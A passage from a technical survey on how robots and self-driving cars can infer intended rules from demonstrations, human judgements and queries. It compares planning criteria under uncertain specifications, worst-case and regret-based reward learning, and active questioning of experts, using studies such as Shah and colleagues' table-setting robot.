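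They also take the intermediate levels of approval as a sign that people don't follow a simple rule. This evidence is weaker, because 60% approval could mean that every participant weighs up the case, or that 60% follow one simple rule and 40% follow another.

Participants' ratings of what would happen if everyone jumped the queue correlated with approval more strongly than any other rating. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same also helps distinguish two reasons for crossing a solid line. If everyone passed broken-down lorries when the road was clear, traffic would keep moving and few people would be worse off, whereas solid lines would stop protecting anybody if everyone crossed them when late. But the correlation doesn't show that participants asked themselves this question before answering, and the researchers didn't test it on driving.

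The size of the benefit and of the harm matters as well. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) told 360 people a story in which a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage a neighbour's property. The damage ranged from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the offers ranged from 100 dollars to a million. Another version replaced the money with a threat to kill Hank's son. Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the severity of the damage, measured by how much a separate group of 100 people thought an owner would demand for it.

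If property rights always took priority over money, the offer should make no difference, and if money always took priority, any gain would justify any damage. A weighted sum fits the pattern better. Levine and colleagues propose that people imagine a negotiation and ask whether the neighbour would accept the deal. For the driver behind the lorry, the other party would be the people in the oncoming lane, who would probably agree to the crossing if it didn't make them brake.

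### What people do and what they approve of

The judgements in these studies are evidence about what people approve of when watching, which may differ from what the same people do. No participant actually jumped a queue, and the annotators who compared simulated drives were not trying to reach a destination themselves. A driver who is late for work may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist and still disapprove when another driver does it.

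A soft rule and a strict rule that drivers break for convenience look the same in recordings. Asking people whether the crossing was acceptable could help tell them apart, if their answers reflect what they would want a car to do.

Helou and colleagues asked annotators which of two drives was more reasonable, and an annotator who thought both were unacceptable still had to choose one. Since nearly every drive broke some rule, a learner shouldn't treat the chosen drives as behaviour that people would permit. People in the queue study judged directly whether an act was acceptable, but they were not asked to choose between two violations, which a car may have to do.

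Viewers also have different information from drivers. Helou and colleagues point out that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and their videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Recorded driving is more realistic but contains few rare or dangerous situations, while a simulator can produce as many as needed. They recommend using both kinds of data.

A learner that uses both drivers' behavior and viewers' judgments should keep the two kinds of data separate. Suppose 80% of drivers cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, but only 30% of viewers find it acceptable. Pooling equal amounts of the two would give 55%, which describes neither group. A self-driving car should use the 80% to predict what the driver behind the cyclist will do, while the 30% is better evidence about whether the car should cross the line.

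## Choosing actions when the intended rules remain uncertain

A learner may still have several candidate rules after using both recordings and viewers' judgements, so engineers need a way to choose an action based on its beliefs about which rules are intended.

### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A drive can satisfy some of the formulas in a belief and violate others. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, Shah and colleagues propose four ways to score such a drive. Let s(φ) be 1 if the drive satisfies the formula φ and −1 if it does not, and let P(φ) be the formula's probability.

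The most likely criterion looks only at the most probable formula, φ*, so the score is s(φ*). Maximum coverage counts formulas and ignores their probabilities, so the score is Σ s(φ). Minimum regret weights each formula by its probability:

Σ P(φ)s(φ).

To use the chance-constrained criterion, engineers choose a risk level δ. They keep formulas, from most to least probable, until the probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drop the rest, and apply the same weighted sum to those they kept.

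Shah and colleagues' "minimum regret" criterion is an average, so a terrible result under an improbable formula has little effect. The name can mislead because researchers often minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), for example, defines a policy's regret as its largest shortfall across several possible decision processes.

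Suppose a lorry has permanently broken down on a road with a solid line. The learner assigns probability 0.3 to the rule "arrive without a collision" and 0.7 to "arrive without a collision and never cross a solid line". The table gives the score of each outcome.

| Criterion | Cross safely and arrive | Wait forever | Collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
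| Minimum regret | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |

The most-likely criterion considers only one formula, and every outcome violates it, so the planner ranks a safe crossing no higher than a crash. The chance-constrained criterion has the same defect when δ is 0.3, because the stricter formula alone reaches the required probability of 0.7. Under the minimum-regret criterion, a safe crossing is the best outcome even though the car probably shouldn't cross, because waiting forever violates both formulas.

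Maximum coverage also favours crossing here, but its scores depend on how many formulas are in the belief. In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a place that a third formula, with a probability of 0.8, requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas instead of the probable one, while minimum regret does the reverse. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

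### One decision process for many formulas

Whether a temporal-logic formula is satisfied depends on history, so Shah and colleagues include what each formula still requires in the state. After every step, they rewrite the formula as the condition the rest of the drive must meet. Once the car has arrived, "arrive without a collision" becomes "don't collide from now on", and they count the formula as satisfied. A collision makes it permanently false.

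On the blocked road, each of the two formulas can be undecided, satisfied or violated, but only five of the nine combinations can occur because a drive that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one. The process ends when both formulas are decided, and it gives a reward only then: 1 for arriving without crossing, −0.4 for arriving after a safe crossing and −1 for a collision. In one of Shah and colleagues' own examples, only 5 of 12 combinations can occur. In the worst case, the number of possible combinations still grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

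Combining this process with a model of the environment gives an ordinary MDP that any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. An action's effect on the world doesn't depend on which formulas are still undecided, so the learner can update its estimates for every combination from a single attempt. In tests, an agent that did this learned faster and more consistently than one that did not.

However, the MDP does not quite match the original scores. While the car waits, both formulas remain undecided and contribute 0, so waiting forever earns 0 instead of −1. This is more than the −0.4 for a safe crossing, so the car never moves. Engineers could fix this by setting a deadline and treating an unfinished trip as a failure. They could also give violated formulas 0 instead of −1, which would raise the score of a safe crossing to 0.3 and leave waiting at 0. Shah and colleagues' experiments wouldn't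 have exposed the problem, because the agents could always earn a positive reward by finishing.

Adding a deadline creates a different problem, because missing it scores −1, the same as a collision. If the only gaps in the oncoming traffic carry a 90% risk of collision, pulling out scores −0.94 on average, so the car pulls out rather than miss the deadline. The formulas treat every failure as equally bad, whereas a rulebook can rank avoiding collisions above everything else.

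The formulas also don't penalize delay. If the lorry will move in ten minutes, waiting satisfies both formulas and scores 1. Even if the learner had only 1% confidence in the prohibition, crossing would score 0.98, and the car would still wait. A discount factor would lower the score for waiting, but engineers would have to decide how much a ten-minute delay should lower it.

### Setting a table under uncertainty

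Shah and colleagues tested their planner on the dinner-table task, using a belief that the learner inferred from 30 of the recorded demonstrations. The belief contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. Shah and Shah's earlier poster ranks it third and gives the leading formula a probability of 0.28.

The two plates and the bowl must be placed in a required order, so only 6,720 of the 40,320 possible orders for placing the eight objects are valid. In simulation, each placement succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers ran 20,000 simulated trials for each version of the planner, but they did not test maximum coverage on this task.

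| Criterion | Formulas used | Combinations to track | Runs that broke a constraint | Different orders produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot that followed it broke a constraint in about half of its runs, as expected if it put two objects down in a random order. On a physical robot arm, the most likely criterion led to violations in 8 of 20 runs, and the other versions led to none.

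Shah and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between creativity, measured by the number of different orders, and the risk of breaking a constraint. The most likely criterion looks more creative than it is, since at least 3,495 of its 10,215 orders were invalid. The other three versions do show the trade-off. Minimum regret produced the least variety because it also satisfied orderings from improbable formulas, many of them unnecessary, though harmless on this task.

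Most of the benefit came from using a few formulas instead of one. Going from one formula to three cut the violations from 10,080 to 13, and adding the other 22 prevented only ten more. If the true formula did rank fourth, the version with three formulas did not include it, so those three must together have contained the missing constraint.

### Doubt about the rule or tolerance for breaking it

*Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* treats the centreline case as a belief over formulas, and claims that satisfying all the formulas is sufficient for safety but that not all of them are necessary. If the lorry never moves, no drive can satisfy both formulas, so the car can't meet the sufficient condition. Even a drive that satisfies all the formulas is safe only if they cover every danger. For example, staying 2 metres behind the vehicle in front at high speed is unsafe, even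 if the car arrives without colliding or crossing a line.

If safety means avoiding harm, an agent can be safe without satisfying every candidate formula. A driver who crosses when the road is empty harms nobody, whichever formula is correct. But whether the crossing was acceptable depends on what the probabilities mean.

The probabilities could express doubt about which single rule is the true one. Shah and colleagues define them this way in the later paper, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is the true specification. A drive is then acceptable only if it satisfies the true formula, which the car doesn't know. A safe crossing has a 30% chance of being acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) notes that the minimum-regret score depends linearly on this chance, and the −0.4 in the table is 2 × 0.3 − 1.

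But the driver in the workshop abstract knows the rule and crosses anyway, so doubt about the rule describes that driver poorly. The numbers could instead express tolerance for partial compliance, with experts giving a weight of 0.7 to staying behind the line and arriving, and 0.3 to arriving by any safe route. A safe crossing then partly complies, even though the rule is certain. Similarly, weights that reflect disagreement among several experts need not imply uncertainty about the rule, because each expert may be clear about what they want.

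More recordings should reduce doubt about which rule experts intend, but not experts' tolerance for crossing. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that crossing is 4 units worse than waiting under the strict rule and 4 units better under the looser one, with β at 1. If a probability of 0.3 for the looser rule expresses doubt, one more recorded crossing raises it to 0.96, and raises the score of a safe crossing from −0.4 to 0.92. If the 0.3 instead means that experts accept crossing in three cases out of ten, a thousand more recordings will only confirm it.

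A learner that assumes the experts share a single rule can become certain of one even when the assumption is wrong, so its certainty does not prove that they had one rule in mind. If three of ten drivers cross and seven wait, the same model favours the strict rule by about nine million to one and treats the three crossings as mistakes, even though the drivers meant to cross.

If engineers are unsure of the rule, it makes sense to gather more evidence before the car crosses. But if experts tolerate some violations, somebody has to decide how much compliance is enough, and more evidence about the rule won't settle that.

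### Planning for the worst reward

Learners that infer reward functions face the same choice when several candidates remain. A reward function written by an engineer can also leave doubt about what was intended, because the engineer had only certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that an engineer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what the engineer really wants. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate is to be the intended reward.

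In their example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and forgets that there might be lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the learner considers both. It then draws a sample of reward functions from its belief and picks the route whose reward is highest in the worst case:

max over routes ξ of min over sampled weights w of w · φ(ξ),

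where φ(ξ) lists the features of the route. In simple simulated worlds, this robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often went through it. Both did worse when the engineer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The earlier open-road example is similarly ambiguous, because drivers staying in lane is consistent with a penalty of 0, 5 or 500 points for crossing the line. Suppose the three penalties are equally likely, each second of delay loses one point, and a vehicle will block the lane for 200 seconds. A car that maximises the average reward crosses, because the average penalty is about 168 points and waiting loses 200. A car that plans for the worst case waits, because the penalty could be 500.

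The worst case also depends on where engineers set the zero point of each candidate reward function, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which action is best, but adding a different constant to each candidate can change which one looks worst. The car can therefore act differently even when its belief about the candidates is the same. If engineers set the reward for waiting to 0 under every candidate, crossing is worth −300 at worst and the car waits. If they set the reward for crossing to 0 instead, waiting is worth −200 at worst and the car crosses.

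Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several such reference points. Setting the starting state's reward to 0 makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure about rewards. Using the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests, probably because the test environments were similar. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because no single sampled reward function then had to penalise every dangerous kind of terrain.

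Planning for the worst case keeps the robot away from anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. They propose a weighted combination of the average and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the 200-second delay, crossing is about 32 points better than waiting on average but 300 points worse in the worst third of cases, so the car crosses only if engineers give the average more than 90% of the weight. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning and reports large improvements over other imitation methods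 when demonstrations leave the reward very ambiguous.

### Limiting regret across candidate rewards

Minimising the worst regret avoids the problem of the arbitrary constant, because regret compares two policies under the same reward function. For the 200-second delay, crossing has a regret of 300 if the true penalty is 500, and waiting has a regret of 200 if the penalty is 0. A car that must do one or the other therefore waits. This criterion is less cautious than planning for the worst reward, as the table shows.

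| What the car optimises | Crosses if the delay exceeds (penalties 0, 5, 500) | Crosses if the delay exceeds (penalties 0, 5, 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 168 seconds | 1,668 seconds |
| Worst regret | 250 seconds | 2,500 seconds |
| Worst reward | 500 seconds | 5,000 seconds |

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to keep its worst-case regret low across a set of candidate reward functions. They argue that the reward function that best fits the demonstrations can still be wrong for the task. They call a reward function task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. Since a learner can't check task alignment directly, their candidate set includes all the reward functions under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best.

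Zhou and Li train the policy they want to deploy alongside a rival policy that approximates the best possible behaviour under the current reward function. They search for the candidate reward that makes the performance gap between the two policies as large as possible, and train the first policy to close it. This produces an acceptable policy only if the candidate set contains task-aligned rewards and some policy does reasonably well under all the candidates. They expect these conditions to hold more easily for tasks that either succeed or fail.

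The size of the set is critical. The method reduces to ordinary IRL if the set contains only the best-fitting reward function, and no policy can do well under all of the reward functions if the set contains every possible one. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting its size based on the results, which is easier in a simulator than on a real road.

In simulated mazes where the agent sees only a small area in front of it, the method learned successful policies from less practice than the IRL methods it was built on, with either one or ten demonstrations. It also did better than those methods on mazes with different layouts from the demonstrated one. On four simulated walking and running tasks with fixed data, it raised the average score on three and matched the existing method on the other. None of these tasks had experts who broke a rule on purpose.

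In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner does almost perfectly in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that training for the highest average reward can produce this policy if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, and that training to minimise the worst-case regret can't, because it concentrates on the mazes where the policy falls short.

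If only one road in a thousand is blocked, a policy of never crossing looks nearly optimal on average. Minimising regret would make blocked roads more common in training. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward is reliable in these rare situations. A learner that doesn't know the penalty for crossing lacks such a reward, so it could not learn whether to cross by practising on more blocked roads.

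### When caution becomes paralysis

Engineers can calculate how much harm the remaining ambiguity could cause. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible reward set, and call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues' earlier test shows only whether ambiguity is harmless, while this measure also shows how harmful it could be.

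Behind the ten-minute lorry, the car should cross whether the penalty is 0, 5 or 500 points, so not knowing the penalty does no harm. Behind the fifteen-second bus, it should wait, which scores at most 15 points less than crossing. The ambiguity does the most harm at a delay of 250 seconds, where either choice could score 250 points less than the other, so another demonstration would be most valuable there.

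Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. The learner estimates how strongly she prefers one policy to another, and the true value is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were compatible with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary compatible value could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution, in which case engineers need more feedback or must settle for a weaker guarantee.

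A car is paralysed if no delay is long enough to make it cross. If the largest possible penalty is 500, all three cars in the table eventually cross. But the open-road recordings put no upper limit on the penalty, so a car that plans for the worst case waits forever. Minimising regret doesn't help, because the possible regret from crossing has no limit either. Engineers again have to choose a cap themselves.

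Strict constraints can leave a robot unable to act even sooner. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that a robot often can't obey every constraint that might explain its demonstrations. In a cluttered home, the demonstrations leave so much space possibly forbidden that the robot may have no permitted path to its goal. They compute every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, then look for a plan that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. On the blocked road, this would rule out crossing unless ε were at least 0.7, far more risk than engineers would normally accept for a physical hazard.

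Their robot avoids getting stuck by updating its belief as it moves. It follows a plan, records what its sensors detect about the constraints, and plans again. In simulations with a robot arm and a quadrotor, this was safer and more efficient than the methods they compared it with. The approach works because sensors can detect whether a space is occupied, but they can't detect whether a car is allowed to cross a solid line. The car would find the same empty lane either way, and it would learn nothing about the rule by waiting behind the lorry.

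## Asking the expert which rule was meant

A learner that can't tell which rule was meant can ask a person. People have limited time, though, and many questions wouldn't help the learner narrow down the possibilities. A useful question describes a situation in which the learner's remaining hypotheses predict different answers.

### What a question is worth

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question whose answer should provide the most information:

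I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis).

H is entropy in bits, and the average weights each hypothesis by its probability. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 if the answer is certain and 1 if both answers are equally likely. The formula therefore favours questions whose answer the learner can't predict but the expert can give with confidence.

Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.7 to the strict rule and 0.3 to a rule with an exception for obstructions, and the expert never answers wrongly. The learner asks whether the car may pass a broken-down lorry when the oncoming lane is empty. The strict rule predicts "no" and the exception predicts "yes", so the answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The second term is zero because each hypothesis determines the answer, so the question gains the learner 0.88 bits, which is all of its uncertainty. Asking whether the car may pull out 30 metres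 in front of an oncoming car gains it nothing, since both rules predict "no".

A question can also be worthless because it is too hard. If the learner shows the expert two drives that differ by a centimetre and asks which is better, the learner can't predict the answer, but the expert can only guess. The learner's uncertainty about the answer and the expert's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so they cancel out. Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older method, which ignores the expert's uncertainty, rates a choice between two identical movements as highly as any other question. In their example, a learner using that method asks whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

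The wording of the question matters as well. A driver with a soft rule and a driver who breaks a strict rule for convenience would both answer "yes" to "Would you cross here?", so their answers don't show which rule they hold. "Should the car cross here?" distinguishes them, because only the driver with the soft rule would answer "yes". If the two readings are equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information.

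People sometimes give wrong answers. If the expert in the lorry example errs one time in ten, the question's value falls from 0.88 to 0.46 bits, and a "yes" raises the probability of the exception from 0.3 to 0.79 instead of to 1. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found worse inconsistency among 50 people who judged a learner's behaviour in three games. They gave very different feedback on near-identical stretches of play. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests repeating questions to estimate how much a person's answers vary. A second "yes" would raise the probability of the exception to 0.97 if the errors were independent. It would add little if the expert had misunderstood the question, because they would probably misunderstand it again.

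Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer questions about simulated tasks and 12 answer questions about a physical robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the new method's questions easier. The researchers had first asked them to rank the features of the task to help them answer consistently, so the study doesn't show how consistent people are without that help.

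To avoid tiring people, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's value and prove that the learner should stop when no question's value exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 bits, the learner would ask the lorry question of the expert who never errs but not of the one who errs one time in ten. Engineers have to choose the penalty, and bits don't measure how much an answer matters, so a question about a kind of road that the car will never use could also be worth 0.88 bits.

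### Choosing where the expert should drive

The learner can also ask for a demonstration in a situation of its choice. A simple strategy is to pick situations where the expert's action is hardest to predict, but this can fail when the expert has no preference between actions. A driver who finds two identical parking bays will choose each half the time, however much the learner knows about the driver's goals. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier method of this kind can keep requesting demonstrations in such a situation forever.

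Their own method looks for demonstrations that would reveal mistakes in the learner's current policy. For each state and alternative action, it asks whether the policy's choice is at least as good, slightly worse, or worse by at least ε(1 − γ), where ε is the total loss that engineers will accept. The threshold is this small because losses add up. A policy that loses ε(1 − γ) at every step loses

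ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

in total. The learner then requests the demonstration that should provide the most information about these comparisons. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, assuming a Boltzmann expert with a known β and finitely many states and actions.

If a car will only meet lorries that would delay it by ten minutes, this method would not query the expert about whether the crossing penalty is 5 or 500, because the car should cross with either penalty. A method that tries to learn the reward itself would keep querying the expert.

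In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics instead, such as whether the expert drives a small car or a loaded van. Its reward transferred as well as those learned by the comparison methods, with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations. Letting the learner choose the tasks similarly helped in Repeated IRL.

### Showing the teacher a doubtful attempt

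A robot can ask about a rule by doing something that might break it. For example, in Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot performs a whole task and a teacher marks the result acceptable or unacceptable.

In their example, a robot setting a table knows that it must put down a bowl and leave out the fork. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to a further rule that the plate must come before the bowl. A robot that plans for minimum regret puts down the plate and then the bowl. This satisfies both candidate specifications, so the teacher would approve either way and the robot would not learn which one is correct. To find out, it should put down the bowl without the plate.

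The robot chooses the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. It can find this execution using the minimum-regret score, as in the previous section. If the teacher never makes a mistake, as Shah and colleagues assume, this choice also provides the most information, because the second term of the formula is zero and the entropy of the answer is highest when the probability is 0.5.

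On the permanently blocked road, a safe crossing has a 0.3 probability of being acceptable, while waiting forever and colliding each have a probability of zero. The car would therefore ask the expert by crossing, even though crossing is probably forbidden by its own estimate. Engineers would want to run this query in a simulator.

Shah and colleagues compared three ways of training a learner, all starting with two demonstrations of a simulated task with up to five places to visit and five to avoid. The active learner then performed one to six executions of its choice for the teacher to label. A second learner performed random actions instead, and a third received the same number of extra demonstrations. They ran 200 trials, each with a different true formula, for each number of executions.

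The active learner's beliefs were closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The learner given only demonstrations became about as confident but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, similar demonstrations made it favour formulas with unnecessary clauses, much as trips without a crossing favoured "never cross a solid line" in an earlier example. An active learner can test a clause it is unsure of by breaking it, which an expert may never have reason to do.

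They also tested the active method with 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video link during the pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations of setting a table and then judged three of the robot's attempts. The robot made no mistakes in the final test runs. The median similarity between its belief and the true formula was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main task, which required two plates and a bowl in a set order, the true formula was ranked most probable for 14 of 21 participants. In a task where the cutlery was optional and the small plate forbidden, it was ranked most probable for two of six.

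This study had no comparison group, so the evidence that asking works better than watching comes only from the simulations. The researchers also gave participants the rules. Each label covers a whole execution, so a teacher who rejects a drive that crosses the line and passes too close to a cyclist doesn't reveal which of the two was wrong.

### What the expert neglected to show

A person who demonstrates several things at once may neglect some of them. Suppose ten drivers pass cyclists and always keep well clear of oncoming cars, but leave between half a metre and two metres of space beside the cyclist. They may not care about the gap, or they may have been concentrating on the traffic.

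Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this ambiguity with a separate rationality parameter for each feature. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they demonstrated it. If βᵢθᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations can't show which of the two numbers is small.

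The Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) system first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore the feature to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model then removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot names a neglected feature, says it is uncertain how to handle that feature, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. To infer the reward, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

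ASQ therefore separates indifference from neglect partly by assuming that people care about the usual things. It might ask someone with unusual preferences to focus on a feature that doesn't matter to them. Merker and colleagues propose that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

High variation in a feature can also come from a precise rule. Drivers who cross solid lines only to pass obstructions spend several seconds over the line on some trips and none on others. ASQ might classify time over the line as neglected and give the original recordings little weight for that feature, even though those recordings contain the evidence for the exception.

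In simulations, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee past a person and a laptop. ASQ generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than a system that asked about random features. It also worked when there were irrelevant objects on the table.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a physical robot arm. Before each set of demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature, showed its current behaviour, or gave no guidance. The inferred reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

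Most of this difference came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted those from all three conditions in the same way, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The special weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on, so naming the feature still helps. But the study doesn't establish that people gave much better demonstrations as a result. It also doesn't test whether ASQ can recognise indifference, because the researchers told participants which four objectives mattered, and the robot always named the right feature.

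The robot's request was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the cup as far from the laptop as they could, while others showed a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than before. Similarly, a driver asked to "focus on the solid line" might stay far from it or show when to cross it.

### Easier questions and tired teachers

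Participants found giving demonstrations no less work when the robot named a feature, and only five of the 12 preferred that condition. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated movements. It builds on *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which uses demonstrations to form a belief and then questions to refine it.

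In the follow-up, the robot revises its beliefs before asking any questions. It keeps what it inferred about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The most informative questions are then mostly about the neglected features. In simulations, the resulting behaviour scored 13% higher after five questions than with the standard method, and 31% higher in the most favourable case.

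The robot can also tell people which feature to consider when they answer. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined because the robot could not learn from the answers how to balance that feature against others. A learner that asked only about the gap beside the cyclist would not learn how many extra seconds over the line a wider gap was worth.

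In a study with 12 people, changing the belief and naming the feature each improved the inferred reward. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. Participants reported much less physical demand than people in the earlier study who had guided the robot by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a workload scale), but with physical demand left out, the workload scores did not differ significantly (20.1 against 22.7). Merker and colleagues measured workload after each set of 20 questions, but not whether people's answers got worse as they went on.

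### Ranking drives by severity

An expert can also sort recorded drives into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. This could reveal whether a driver crossed for convenience, because such a driver might put their own crossing in the "bad" group.

The usual model of preferences does not capture how much worse one group is than another. Suppose an expert ranks staying in lane above a safe crossing, and a safe crossing above forcing an oncoming car to brake. Penalties of 10 and 20 give this order, and so do penalties of 10 and 1,000. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, add a margin m to the model. The probability that the expert prefers drive A to drive B becomes

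exp(βR_A − m) / (exp(βR_A − m) + exp(βR_B)),

where R is the average reward per step. With β at 1 and no margin, a difference of 2 in reward explains a preference with probability 0.88. With a margin of 2, the difference has to be 4 to explain it equally well, so the learner infers more widely separated rewards.

The expert gives the relative size of the gaps, for example that "very bad" is four times as far below "bad" as "bad" is below "good". The learner tries different margins and keeps those that reproduce this ratio. In a simulated navigation task with true penalties of 10 and 100, adding margins brought the inferred penalties much closer to the true ones. However, Papadimitriou and Brown took the ratio from the true rewards, whereas people might estimate it badly. They also generated the demonstrations with trained policies.

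In two simulated running tasks, their method located a forbidden region with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, compared with about 70 and 103 for Gaurav and colleagues' method for soft constraints. It also took less than an hour, compared with about six hours for the other method. But it was given 100 demonstrations labelled as bad in each task, while the other method was given only supposedly good ones, some of which broke the constraint. The comparison therefore shows how useful such labels are more than it shows which algorithm is better.

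### Instructions that narrow the candidates

An expert can also say which features matter. If the expert says "Watch for oncoming traffic when you pass something", the learner knows to consider the oncoming lane and the obstruction, and to ignore the time of day. That would remove accidental rules such as the earlier "never cross at night".

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the parts of the state that matter for a given instruction. During training, they randomly change the other parts and penalise the learner if its reward changes too. This is safer than deleting the other parts, because the language model sometimes leaves something important off the list. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hands over a mug, a learner that used instructions without such a list needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

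Instructions can also be ambiguous, and demonstrations can clarify them. If someone says "Stay away" while guiding the robot around a laptop, the language model compares the movement with the shortest path and infers that the person meant the laptop. The model recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. Similarly, a driving instructor's "not here" could refer to the bend, the solid line or the cyclist, and the learner could compare the instructor's path with the fastest one to find out which.

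*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses expert demonstrations to improve the wording of an instruction. With the original wording, a vision-language model often judged a task complete too early. A search using three demonstrations found a wording that eliminated these errors in the example reported. But some of the new wordings described visual patterns that weren't in the scene, so engineers couldn't read them as statements of what the expert wanted.

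Engineers can also translate instructions into temporal logic. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, some recent methods consider guarantees that the translation is correct. Such a guarantee would not help if a driver said "never cross a solid line" and then crossed one to pass a lorry, because the formula would correctly express a rule that the driver doesn't follow.

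None of these studies measured how often people state rules that they don't follow. Hwang and colleagues derived their simulated instructions from the same preferences as the demonstrations, so the two always agreed. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) comes closer. Five volunteers compared pairs of robot movements with each movement's score displayed above it, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy. But the researchers had written the scoring rule, so the volunteers weren't contradicting themselves.

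Engineers could test for contradictions by asking an expert to state the rule and, separately, to judge individual drives. If the expert says that cars must never cross a solid line but approves of a video of a car crossing one to pass a lorry, the engineers should ask whether the rule has an exception or the approval was a mistake.

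## Rule-breaking examples in the training of language models

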